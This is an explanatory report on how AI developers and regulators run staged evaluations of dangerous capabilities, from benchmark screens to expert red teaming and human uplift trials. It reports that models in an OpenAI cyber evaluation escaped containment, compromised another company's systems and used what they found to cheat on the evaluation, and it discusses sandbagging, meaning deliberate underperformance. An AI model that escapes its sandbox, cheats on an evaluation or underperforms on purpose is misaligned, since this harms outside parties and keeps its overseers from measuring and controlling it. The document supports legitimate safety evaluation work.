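# Staged evaluation of dangerous capabilities in AI models, and the qualifications of evaluators

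## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why is it done in stages?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, either through misuse or by acting on its own. The models tested are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Evaluators most often test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attack computer systems, or do AI research without human direction. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and sometimes during training, to decide whether to release it and what safeguards it needs.

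Evaluation usually starts with a first screen, a quick and broad set of tests used to decide whether a model needs a closer look. If it does, domain experts carry out a specialist assessment, testing the model more slowly for particular ways it could lead to harm.

### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm. Skill in biology or programming does not qualify by itself. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a novice with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot for help working with a dangerous pathogen. Reciting textbook virology would help little, because the novice could find the same material in a library. But if the chatbot could work out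 why the novice's experiment failed, it might remove the obstacle that would otherwise have ended the attempt. The novice would still need materials and a laboratory, which a chatbot does not supply.

A threat model makes such a story testable by describing who could cause a given harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The choice of actor matters a lot, and developers do not agree about it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic's policy refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentions an individual with only introductory biology experience. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actor. A model that gives a science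 graduate enough help to cause harm may not give a beginner enough, so a test result means little until the evaluator has specified whom the model is supposed to be helping.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which a model requires further safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, places the threshold where access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Such thresholds are hard to define. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to do harm. They acknowledge that somebody must decide what "meaningfully" means, and which weapons count, before anyone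 can design a test. They also note that evaluators cannot test continuously. Developers therefore design evaluations to flag a model while it is still some months, or some amount of training computation, short of the threshold.

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give, through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. Without it, a low score is ambiguous, because a model with safety training may refuse a question it could have answered. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its report on members' practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, that some teams keep "low-refusal" versions of a model only for testing. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) by up to twenty times. They would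 like evaluators to match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but there is always another technique to try, and they leave open how much effort is enough.

Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than with other available resources. For harmful uses, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists these resources as open documents, search engines and ordinary software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used the word differently, for the gain of one model version over another, which involves no people. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing each new model only with models already on the market, because a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals.

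### The kinds of test, from cheap to costly

Evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a weapon to see whether a chatbot helps, so they choose a safe proxy task that they believe correlates with the dangerous ability. Proxies that take fewer resources to run usually resemble the real task less closely.

Question sets are the least expensive type of evaluation. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research skills, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover the practical know-how of a virology laboratory. Once experts have written the questions, a computer can give them to any number of models and mark the multiple-choice answers, though open-ended answers may need a human marker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete a comparison that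 rests mostly on such benchmarks within days. Many sets are public, so developers have little to keep secret, but they have to check that the questions have not leaked into the training data. For the novice with the failed experiment, a question set shows whether the model knows what commonly goes wrong, but not whether the novice could describe the failure properly or carry out the advice.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps. In cybersecurity, this is usually a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Engineers must build that system and the software that lets the model issue commands. They can award partial credit for intermediate milestones, which shows a model's progress before it can finish the whole task. Containing the model is difficult, and such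 tests now need a secure enclosure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

In expert red teaming, specialists act as adversaries. A virologist who knows where beginners fail can question the model on those points, rephrase a question after a vague answer, and judge whether the advice would work in the lab. This takes days or weeks of work from specialists, who are few and busy. Zhang notes that the outcome also depends on which experts took part and what resources they had. Red teams can work with sensitive details that an open benchmark has to leave out, which Raman and colleagues give as one reason red teams are more accurate. Because of these details, much of the work is kept secret. This limits the spread of hazardous information, but it also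 prevents outsiders from checking the quality of a test or comparing it with another developer's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that techniques for eliciting more dangerous performance from a model could also be too sensitive to share.

A human uplift trial tests people like the novice. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results. The method comes from medicine, where the treatment stays the same throughout a trial. In an uplift trial, the provider may update the model partway through, or members of the control group may use a chatbot of their own. *Principles and Guidelines* lists both among the threats to a valid result. If the task involves real laboratory work, staff also have to watch participants directly, both for safety and to collect data, according to *Measuring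 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which calls the whole exercise "expensive and time-consuming".

The expense tends to keep trials small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies, including two laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants and one study with 57 novices who worked only at a computer. Larger trials exist, but they are slow by industry standards. A laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS was citing in the second half of 2026 had tested models from mid-2025.

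### Why the tests come in stages

Running every evaluation on every model would be too expensive, because two weeks of a virologist's time costs far more than a set of multiple-choice questions. For most models, the virologist's time would also be wasted. Many are small or well behind the best available. A model that cannot answer ordinary questions about laboratory technique is unlikely to help a novice through a difficult protocol, so weak evidence is enough to decide against testing it further.

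The same weak evidence is unreliable near a threshold. A high score on virology questions is a reason for an expert to examine the model, but it does not establish that a novice would succeed with the model's help. Staged evaluation therefore uses the first screen to decide which models need expert review. If that screen wrongly clears a dangerous model, the model may never reach an expert. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models forward rather than too few.

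The Forum's report, whose examples are models from early 2025, describes three assessments of increasing depth. A relative capability assessment compares the new model, mostly on benchmarks, with models the developer has already evaluated. It can be enough on its own if the new model is broadly less capable than one that was safe to release without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe and the developer will apply similar safeguards again.

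If the comparison does not settle the question, a bottleneck assessment may. Domain experts identify the steps at which attempts to cause the harm usually fail, and evaluators test whether the model removes those obstacles. For the novice, the bottleneck might be hands-on laboratory skill, so evaluators would test whether the model can guide an untrained person through a protocol. If an essential bottleneck would remain even if everyone had access to the model, the developer can treat the risk as low. For a model near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if evaluators find something worrying. The result depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. In the Forum's example, a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats may still help in ways that nobody tested.

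A threat simulation assessment does not rely on that assumption. Evaluators run a substantial part of the scenario from end to end, using safe stand-ins. Novices attempt the core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without it. The result gives more direct evidence about the real danger and can help the developer judge whether proposed safeguards would be adequate. But the Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than for each release. A developer whose model has passed every identifiable bottleneck may also skip the simulation and put precautionary safeguards in place immediately.

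The Forum presents this sequence of three assessments as a conceptual framework and says that in practice developers often run different tests in parallel or go back and forth between them. For instance, a developer might run an uplift trial early to find out whether a supposed bottleneck really is one. The boundary between bottleneck assessment and threat simulation is also blurred. Some developers install safeguards before they have the results, then continue detailed testing during a limited release.

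In early 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a simpler scheme, which they credit to earlier work by Barrett and colleagues. Under this scheme, developers should first run open benchmarks as a quick, inexpensive check, then commission in-depth red teaming for any model whose score points to high dual-use potential, meaning abilities that serve harmful ends as readily as useful ones. The score itself triggers the red teaming, whereas the Forum's first step depends on a comparison with older models. If a model scored high on biology but no higher than its predecessor, which the developer had released behind strong safeguards, the Berkeley scheme would require red teaming, while under the Forum's scheme the developer could reuse the safeguards and stop testing.

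### Who does the testing

Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Most frontier developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that develops the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some hire red-teamers or subject specialists on contract for the harder cases.

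Independent evaluators include METR, a research nonprofit that tests models on research-engineering tasks, and SecureBio, which concentrates on biology. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, including a variant with the biological safeguards removed. It delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The eighteen days between access and the final report were enough for benchmarks and tests of safeguards, but probably not for a laboratory trial with human participants.

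Governments have their own institutes for this work, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to assess biological risks, but it leaves them wide discretion over method. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that their evaluations are hard to compare as a result, because baselines and reporting formats differ between providers.

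## How does the first screen decide which models need a closer look?

A first screen has to use few enough resources to run on every model in scope, so it tends to measure broad abilities such as reasoning and programming. This assumes that a model weak in those abilities will also be weak in dangerous capabilities.

### Microsoft's leading indicators

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes such a screen, which the company calls the leading indicator assessment. Microsoft develops and uses a wide range of models, many of them designed for speed and efficiency, and wants to reserve deeper testing for the few with advanced capabilities.

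Microsoft first decides whether a model is in scope. It assesses any model covered by the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also assesses any model, its own or another company's, that it has substantially fine-tuned, meaning trained further after the original training. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. If Microsoft does not know how much computation was used to train another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

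Fine-tuning a chatbot on virology papers would normally take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model, well below the one-third threshold, so it would not bring the chatbot into scope by this route. Microsoft would screen the fine-tuned chatbot only if the law already covered the model.

A model in scope then takes benchmarks in six areas:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
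- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft treats these as precursors to the capabilities it is worried about: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For example, a model that can plan over many steps and write complex software has much of what it would need to attack a computer network. The connection is less clear for spatial awareness, and Microsoft does not explain which harm it could lead to.

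Microsoft admits a benchmark to the suite only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. If they already scored 95%, a much better model could score only slightly higher. The benchmark must also measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. And it needs enough questions to average out the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question again.

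The 70% figure is a rule for choosing benchmarks, not a pass mark for models. Any model that demonstrates "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, but the framework gives no threshold score for this. An outsider with all of a model's benchmark results still could not tell whether Microsoft should have given it the deeper assessment.

Microsoft runs the assessment during pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and again when that phase ends. These early runs let the company pause and add protections if a model is improving faster than expected. Microsoft repeats the assessment after post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, and once more before deployment. From then on, it runs the assessment at least every six months, because new tools and further fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

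Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning now available. It intends to move towards testing directly for dangerous capabilities as those tests mature.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

Microsoft's screen picks out models that look strong. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) also uses easy-to-run benchmarks, but to excuse a provider from some outside scrutiny when its new model looks no more dangerous than an accepted one. Providers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

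The provider starts from a safe reference model. This can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and whose report has reached the EU's AI Office. It can also be any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. In both cases the provider must know the model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

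A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, the provider must know of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The test applies separately to each type of risk, so a model could pass the test for cyberattacks and fail it for biological weapons.

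The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what the provider knows about the reference model, but it does not specify the margin's size. Suppose the reference model answers 62% of 400 questions correctly and the new model 61%. If the two results are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either way, so the new model could be almost 6 points better despite its lower score.

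Using several benchmarks together creates the opposite problem. If two models were equally capable and chance decided which scored higher on each of six benchmarks, the new model would have only a 1 in 64 chance of scoring lower on all six. Read literally, the rule would fail most models that are only as capable as the reference. The Code therefore allows a provider to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. That is sensible for a single comparison, but Raman and colleagues' warning about small increases adding up also applies here, because the Code's definition does not clearly prevent a model that passed this way from becoming the reference for the next one.

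A provider whose model qualifies does not have to use independent external evaluators before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a provider's most capable models. It also need not publish a summary of its report on the model. It must still assess the risks itself and justify to the AI Office its claim that the model meets the criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

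The EU comparison decides how much outside scrutiny a model gets, not whether anyone assesses it. The Code also requires lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when the model gains new tools. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment.

### Comparing with other models, or with a fixed score

The relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes also compares a new model with an older one. Some developers first set a compute threshold and don't assess models trained with less computation than that, unless they have specialised abilities. For the remaining models, developers may run part of a benchmark first, then all of it if the early results come close to an area of concern.

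The next decision depends on how far the model seems to be from a capability threshold. If it is far below the threshold, the developer may accept a modest improvement over the older model without further testing, because even a large measurement error would not put the new model near the threshold. Close to the threshold, a small gain in score could be a meaningful step towards danger. Many developers may also decide in advance to carry out a fuller assessment after a set amount of improvement or a set period of time, even if the threshold still appears far away.

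METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. Under it, a developer treats a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data and the model scores below set levels on two kinds of tests. The first kind is general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The second is inexpensive tests of skills more directly related to catastrophic harm, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols or finding flaws in software.

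METR leaves the levels blank for each developer to fill in, but supplies reference scores, mostly from 2024 models. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%. METR advises setting the level well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. A model loses its exemption if it reaches the level on even one benchmark. The developer must then evaluate it thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, and do the same for any later model that uses at least four times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods).

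The template ties its general threshold to the best models of early 2024, so a developer's model can exceed it while staying just as far behind the best current models. By contrast, the Forum reports that models expected to stay well below the frontier typically skip assessment. That is reasonable while even the best models are below the capability thresholds, but once they cross one, a model far behind them can be over that threshold too.

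### Does general ability predict dangerous ability?

All of these screens rely partly on general ability as a guide to dangerous ability. Microsoft's relies on it most, since none of its six areas directly concerns weapons or hacking. METR and the Forum's members rely on it less because they add questions on biology and computer security.

There is good reason to expect general benchmark scores to track dangerous capabilities, because harmful projects draw on ordinary skills. Attacking a power grid, like building a payroll system, requires writing software and planning ahead. The Forum favours benchmarks in mathematics, science and problem-solving because it believes they correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. But neither the Forum nor Microsoft gives a figure for that correlation, and the Forum concedes that developers cannot yet reliably predict what a gain on a particular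 benchmark means for real-world capabilities.

METR's reference scores allow a very rough check of this assumption. As it predicts, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (91.8% to 85.7%), and BioLP-Bench, another test about biological protocols (33% to 20%). However, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on MMLU, with 88.3%, but lost to it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (28.9% to 39.0%). On a test of finding software vulnerabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.1%, against 14.1% for Claude 3 Opus, an older and generally weaker model. A one-point gap could be noise, and a handful of scores from 2024 cannot settle much. But they suggest that "general ability" is several abilities, and that the ranking of two models depends on which ability the evaluator tests.

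The assumption is weakest for models with narrow training. A model trained mainly on biological sequences may be useless at mathematics or programming, and so pass a screen based on general benchmarks, yet still be able to help design something harmful. METR excludes specially trained models from its exemption for this reason, and notes that biological design tools may need measures that its template does not cover. The Forum's exception to the compute floor serves the same purpose. Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning depends on the amount of computation, not the subject matter, so it offers less protection against fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen set of biological data.

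New tools and new kinds of input can change a model's risk without changing its benchmark scores. The novice with the failed experiment, for example, may not know how to describe what went wrong, but could show a photograph of the dish to a new model that accepts images. That model's scores on written questions might not have changed. The Forum gives a similar example of a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks but could assist with laboratory work through a new modality. It recommends that subject experts judge whether such an addition changes the risk. In the Forum's view, basic computer use or a longer context may need no extra testing if it does not meaningfully expand what an adversary could already do.

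The Code covers this case better than a comparison of scores would, because a provider that knows about the photographs must consider them under the third condition. But this works only if the provider notices why they matter.

### When the scores themselves mislead

Even if general ability were a perfect guide, the first screen would have to measure it correctly. Refusals can be mistaken for inability, which is especially a problem when comparing a new model with an older one, because the new model could look less capable only because it refuses more often. Microsoft's general benchmarks are less affected, since few models refuse tasks such as algebra. A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The Forum therefore treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for more testing.

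Leaked test items usually push scores up, because a model trained on the questions may remember the answers without being able to solve similar problems. For a screen with a fixed cut-off, this mostly causes false alarms, which take time to investigate but do not lead to the release of a dangerous model. Leaks can cause a more serious error when the screen compares a new model with an older reference model. If only the reference model was trained on the questions, its inflated score could hide a real improvement in the new one.

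Saturation, where the best models score near the maximum, also hides improvements. If the reference model and the new model both score 97%, the new one might still be far ahead on harder questions. Microsoft's 70% rule is meant to prevent this. Under that rule, MMLU and ProtocolQA would already have been too easy in 2024. METR can still use both, because its template only requires checking whether a model is far behind, and an easy test can show that. Microsoft's approach requires it to keep replacing benchmarks. The same model could score 60% on the old suite and 40% on the new one, so evaluators have to rerun older models before they can compare results over time.

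A benchmark can also contain faulty items. SWE-bench, which the Forum lists as a test of autonomous capabilities, asks a model to fix real problems in software projects and uses automated tests to check the fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 of these problems that human reviewers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026; The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

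Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so the total score reveals little about the size of either effect. The two may also interact, since a model that remembers the original fix could pass a faulty test that a correct new solution would fail. If faulty items keep the best models below 70%, a benchmark could satisfy Microsoft's rule because of its errors rather than its difficulty. Low top scores show that models still have room to improve on a benchmark only if somebody has checked that the remaining problems can be solved.

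### Triggers at other developers

The Forum lists safety frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But it describes practice across the industry and does not say which trigger, such as the compute floor, each company now uses.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 give some idea of how a closer look can begin at the company. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including cybersecurity, which has a capability threshold called "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that a few days of internal evaluations had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity in Astra, an unreleased model. These results, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability. It gathered more evidence, ran more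 evaluations, and on 1 September placed Astra at that level, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The first warning therefore came partly from results in cybersecurity, the dangerous field itself, and partly from programming, which Microsoft would count as a general ability.

The rules may be about to change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 18 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the framework's April 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document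 the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was working on a framework for this. None of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 is a new Preparedness Framework, though one may have been published elsewhere.

OpenAI has meanwhile suggested a measure for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company proposed on 30 November that developers use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

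exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. At one half it would be 2, so lower is better.

Perplexity has some advantages as a first screen, because developers can measure it throughout training, before ordinary benchmarks become informative, and it has no answer key that could contain mistakes. But it is even less directly related to any particular harm than a mathematics test is. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. He also accepts that perplexity does not capture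 gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A screen that relied on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the later improvements that Microsoft's six-monthly tests are supposed to catch. OpenAI has published perplexity results for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

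## What do specialists test that the first screen cannot?

The first screen starts from a model's skills, while specialists work backwards from a particular harm.

### Finding the step that stops an attacker

According to the Frontier Model Forum, domain experts choose the obstacle for a bottleneck assessment by studying past attempts to cause the harm and identifying the barriers that remain today. The barrier might be technical skill, scarce knowledge or an operational problem such as avoiding detection, depending on the threat model. Someone who steals a weapon instead of building it has to get past guards but doesn't need to know how to make one, so a model could do very well on a virology test and still not help with the theft.

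Evaluators then need a safe task that calls on the same ability. Suppose the experts believe that novices mostly fail because they cannot work out why an experiment went wrong. Evaluators can write troubleshooting questions about harmless experiments, including photographs where a real novice could take them, and give the questions to both virologists and novices using the model. If the virologists score 40% and the novices score 15%, troubleshooting is probably still a bottleneck. If the novices score 45%, it may no longer be one. Developers make similar comparisons in other fields. METR's RE-Bench, for example, compares models with human experts on AI research engineering problems.

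Expert performance is a convenient threshold, but the Forum points out that using it assumes the risk stays acceptable until novices come close to expert level. A novice with half an expert's skill might still succeed after enough attempts. The experts' score also depends on how long they had, what they could look up and whether they had any reason to try hard. Results from more realistic tests can help evaluators interpret a model's score. If novices using a model that scored 60% on the troubleshooting questions failed in a real laboratory, a later model with the same score would be less worrying.

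Evaluators also have to decide which kind of user to imitate. A well-funded group might be able to remove the model's safety training, whereas a beginner would probably rely on tricks posted online. When the model fails, evaluators try to work out whether a better prompt or a missing tool would have let it succeed. Because elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a release, the Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvement or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

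A model that passes has removed one obstacle in the threat model, so evaluators test it on the others. If it passes those too, the results can still guide the safeguards or the threat simulation that follows. For example, if the model was much better at troubleshooting than at planning, the developer could focus its filters on questions about failed experiments with pathogens.

Bottleneck assessments usually examine one model at a time, so they can miss the risk from models used together. The Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but poor at carrying them out in detail, and another with the opposite strengths. Each would fail a test on its own, but an attacker could use both.

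### Microsoft's deeper assessment

Microsoft runs what it calls a deeper capability assessment on any model that its leading indicators flag. With advice from outside experts, it first sets out the scenarios, actors and bottlenecks that concern it most, then conducts the assessment in three parts.

The first is capability evaluation, which includes adversarial testing. For each evaluation, Microsoft records the method, the assumptions behind it, the result and any doubts about its validity. Outside specialists may test the model themselves or review tests Microsoft has already run. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide when to involve the outside specialists.

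The second part is elicitation. Microsoft may fine-tune the model for the capability in question, improve its prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Shah and colleagues left open how much of this is enough. Microsoft matches the effort to the resources of the actor in the threat model. That works only if the threat model specifies those resources, and Zhang found that many developers' policies do not. He asks, for example, whether an evaluator should count a model as successful if it solves a task once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

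In the third part, a holistic risk assessment, Microsoft considers factors outside the model, such as other safeguards and the institutions that might prevent the harm. It also assesses how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each capable open-weight release raises this baseline, which makes the next model's added risk look smaller even if the total risk is growing.

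Microsoft then gives the model one of four levels for each capability:

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Some help for a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled actor | Does tasks of a few hours, but needs human help with complex errors |
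| High | Meaningful uplift for an expert with a novel threat, or for someone with a science education with a known one | Meaningful uplift for a low- to medium-skilled actor in highly disruptive attacks | Does a range of tasks that take several days, or most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Meaningful uplift for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled actor with a known one | Meaningful uplift for a low-skilled actor in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies for an expert against well-defended targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

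Microsoft can release a model at the low or medium level with its usual safeguards. A model at the high or critical level needs further review and protections before Microsoft reassesses it. If the protections do not lower it to medium or below, the company says it will pause development and deployment. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but is still researching how to evaluate them and has not set levels for them.

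As with Google DeepMind's threshold, someone has to decide what "meaningful" means. The levels also leave a gap. A model that gave a beginner modest help with a known biological threat would do more than repeat public information, so it would not be rated low. But the CBRN column does not mention low-skilled actors again until the critical level, where the model must lower the barriers significantly. Microsoft's assessors would have to decide how to rate such a model.

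### What expert red teams add

In the red-team exercises that Zhang describes, testers examined how well a model planned new experiments, whether it could tell valuable ideas from poor ones, and how useful it was as a laboratory assistant. Anthropic's work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to the view that the model could speed up research but could not produce truly novel insights. Even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

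Some experts only grade a model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes an exercise in which Google asked specialists to judge how accurately its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions. This exercise checks whether the information is correct, but doesn't require anyone to use it.

A session with an expert could overstate how much the model would help a beginner. A virologist knows which details to ask for, so she may get a useful answer where a novice would get a vague one. She would also notice a mistake that would cause a novice's experiment to fail. Zhang cites work from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that even small differences in participants' expertise, resources or constraints can have large effects on performance. Experts also disagree about how serious the biological risk from AI is, so if only one of them assesses a model, readers cannot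 tell how much the verdict depends on that expert's personal views.

Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, many exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content. They do not establish whether a user could act on that content or could have found it with a search engine. An evaluator could add a baseline by having comparable people attempt the same task without the model, which would turn the exercise into an uplift trial.

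### Simulating the threat

For a threat simulation, developers may use controlled trials to study human misuse, according to the Forum. To study what a model could do without human guidance, they may instead see whether it can complete a cyberattack in a test environment.

Cyberattacks are easier to simulate than biological attacks because real ones also happen on computers. A capture-the-flag exercise usually covers only a limited part of an attack. In a longer simulation, the model has to complete many steps in sequence, and one failure can stop it. According to a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute report cited by CSIS, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

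A model's success on an evaluation still needs checking, because the model may have cheated. According to OpenAI's preliminary account of the Hugging Face incident, models escaped from an evaluation and obtained information that helped them cheat on it. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but any score they earned with that information would not have measured their ability to do the assigned tasks.

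For human misuse, the Forum describes combining the uplift found in a trial with other estimates to judge the real-world risk. In its simplest form, the expected number of additional successful attacks would be

N × q × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of people who might be capable of an attempt, q is the share who would make one, and p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without the model. A trial helps with the last term only. Estimates of N and q come from elsewhere and are very uncertain, and the Forum says there is no consensus on how to do the calculation.

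Even p₁ and p₀ cannot be taken directly from a trial. To run one properly, researchers have to give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that, so success rates in a trial could be too high. A trial that finds no effect is not fully reassuring either, because a slightly different scenario or a larger group might have revealed one.

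### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers held 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were closer to the science students in Anthropic's policy than to complete beginners.

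Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells growing, assemble DNA, produce a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

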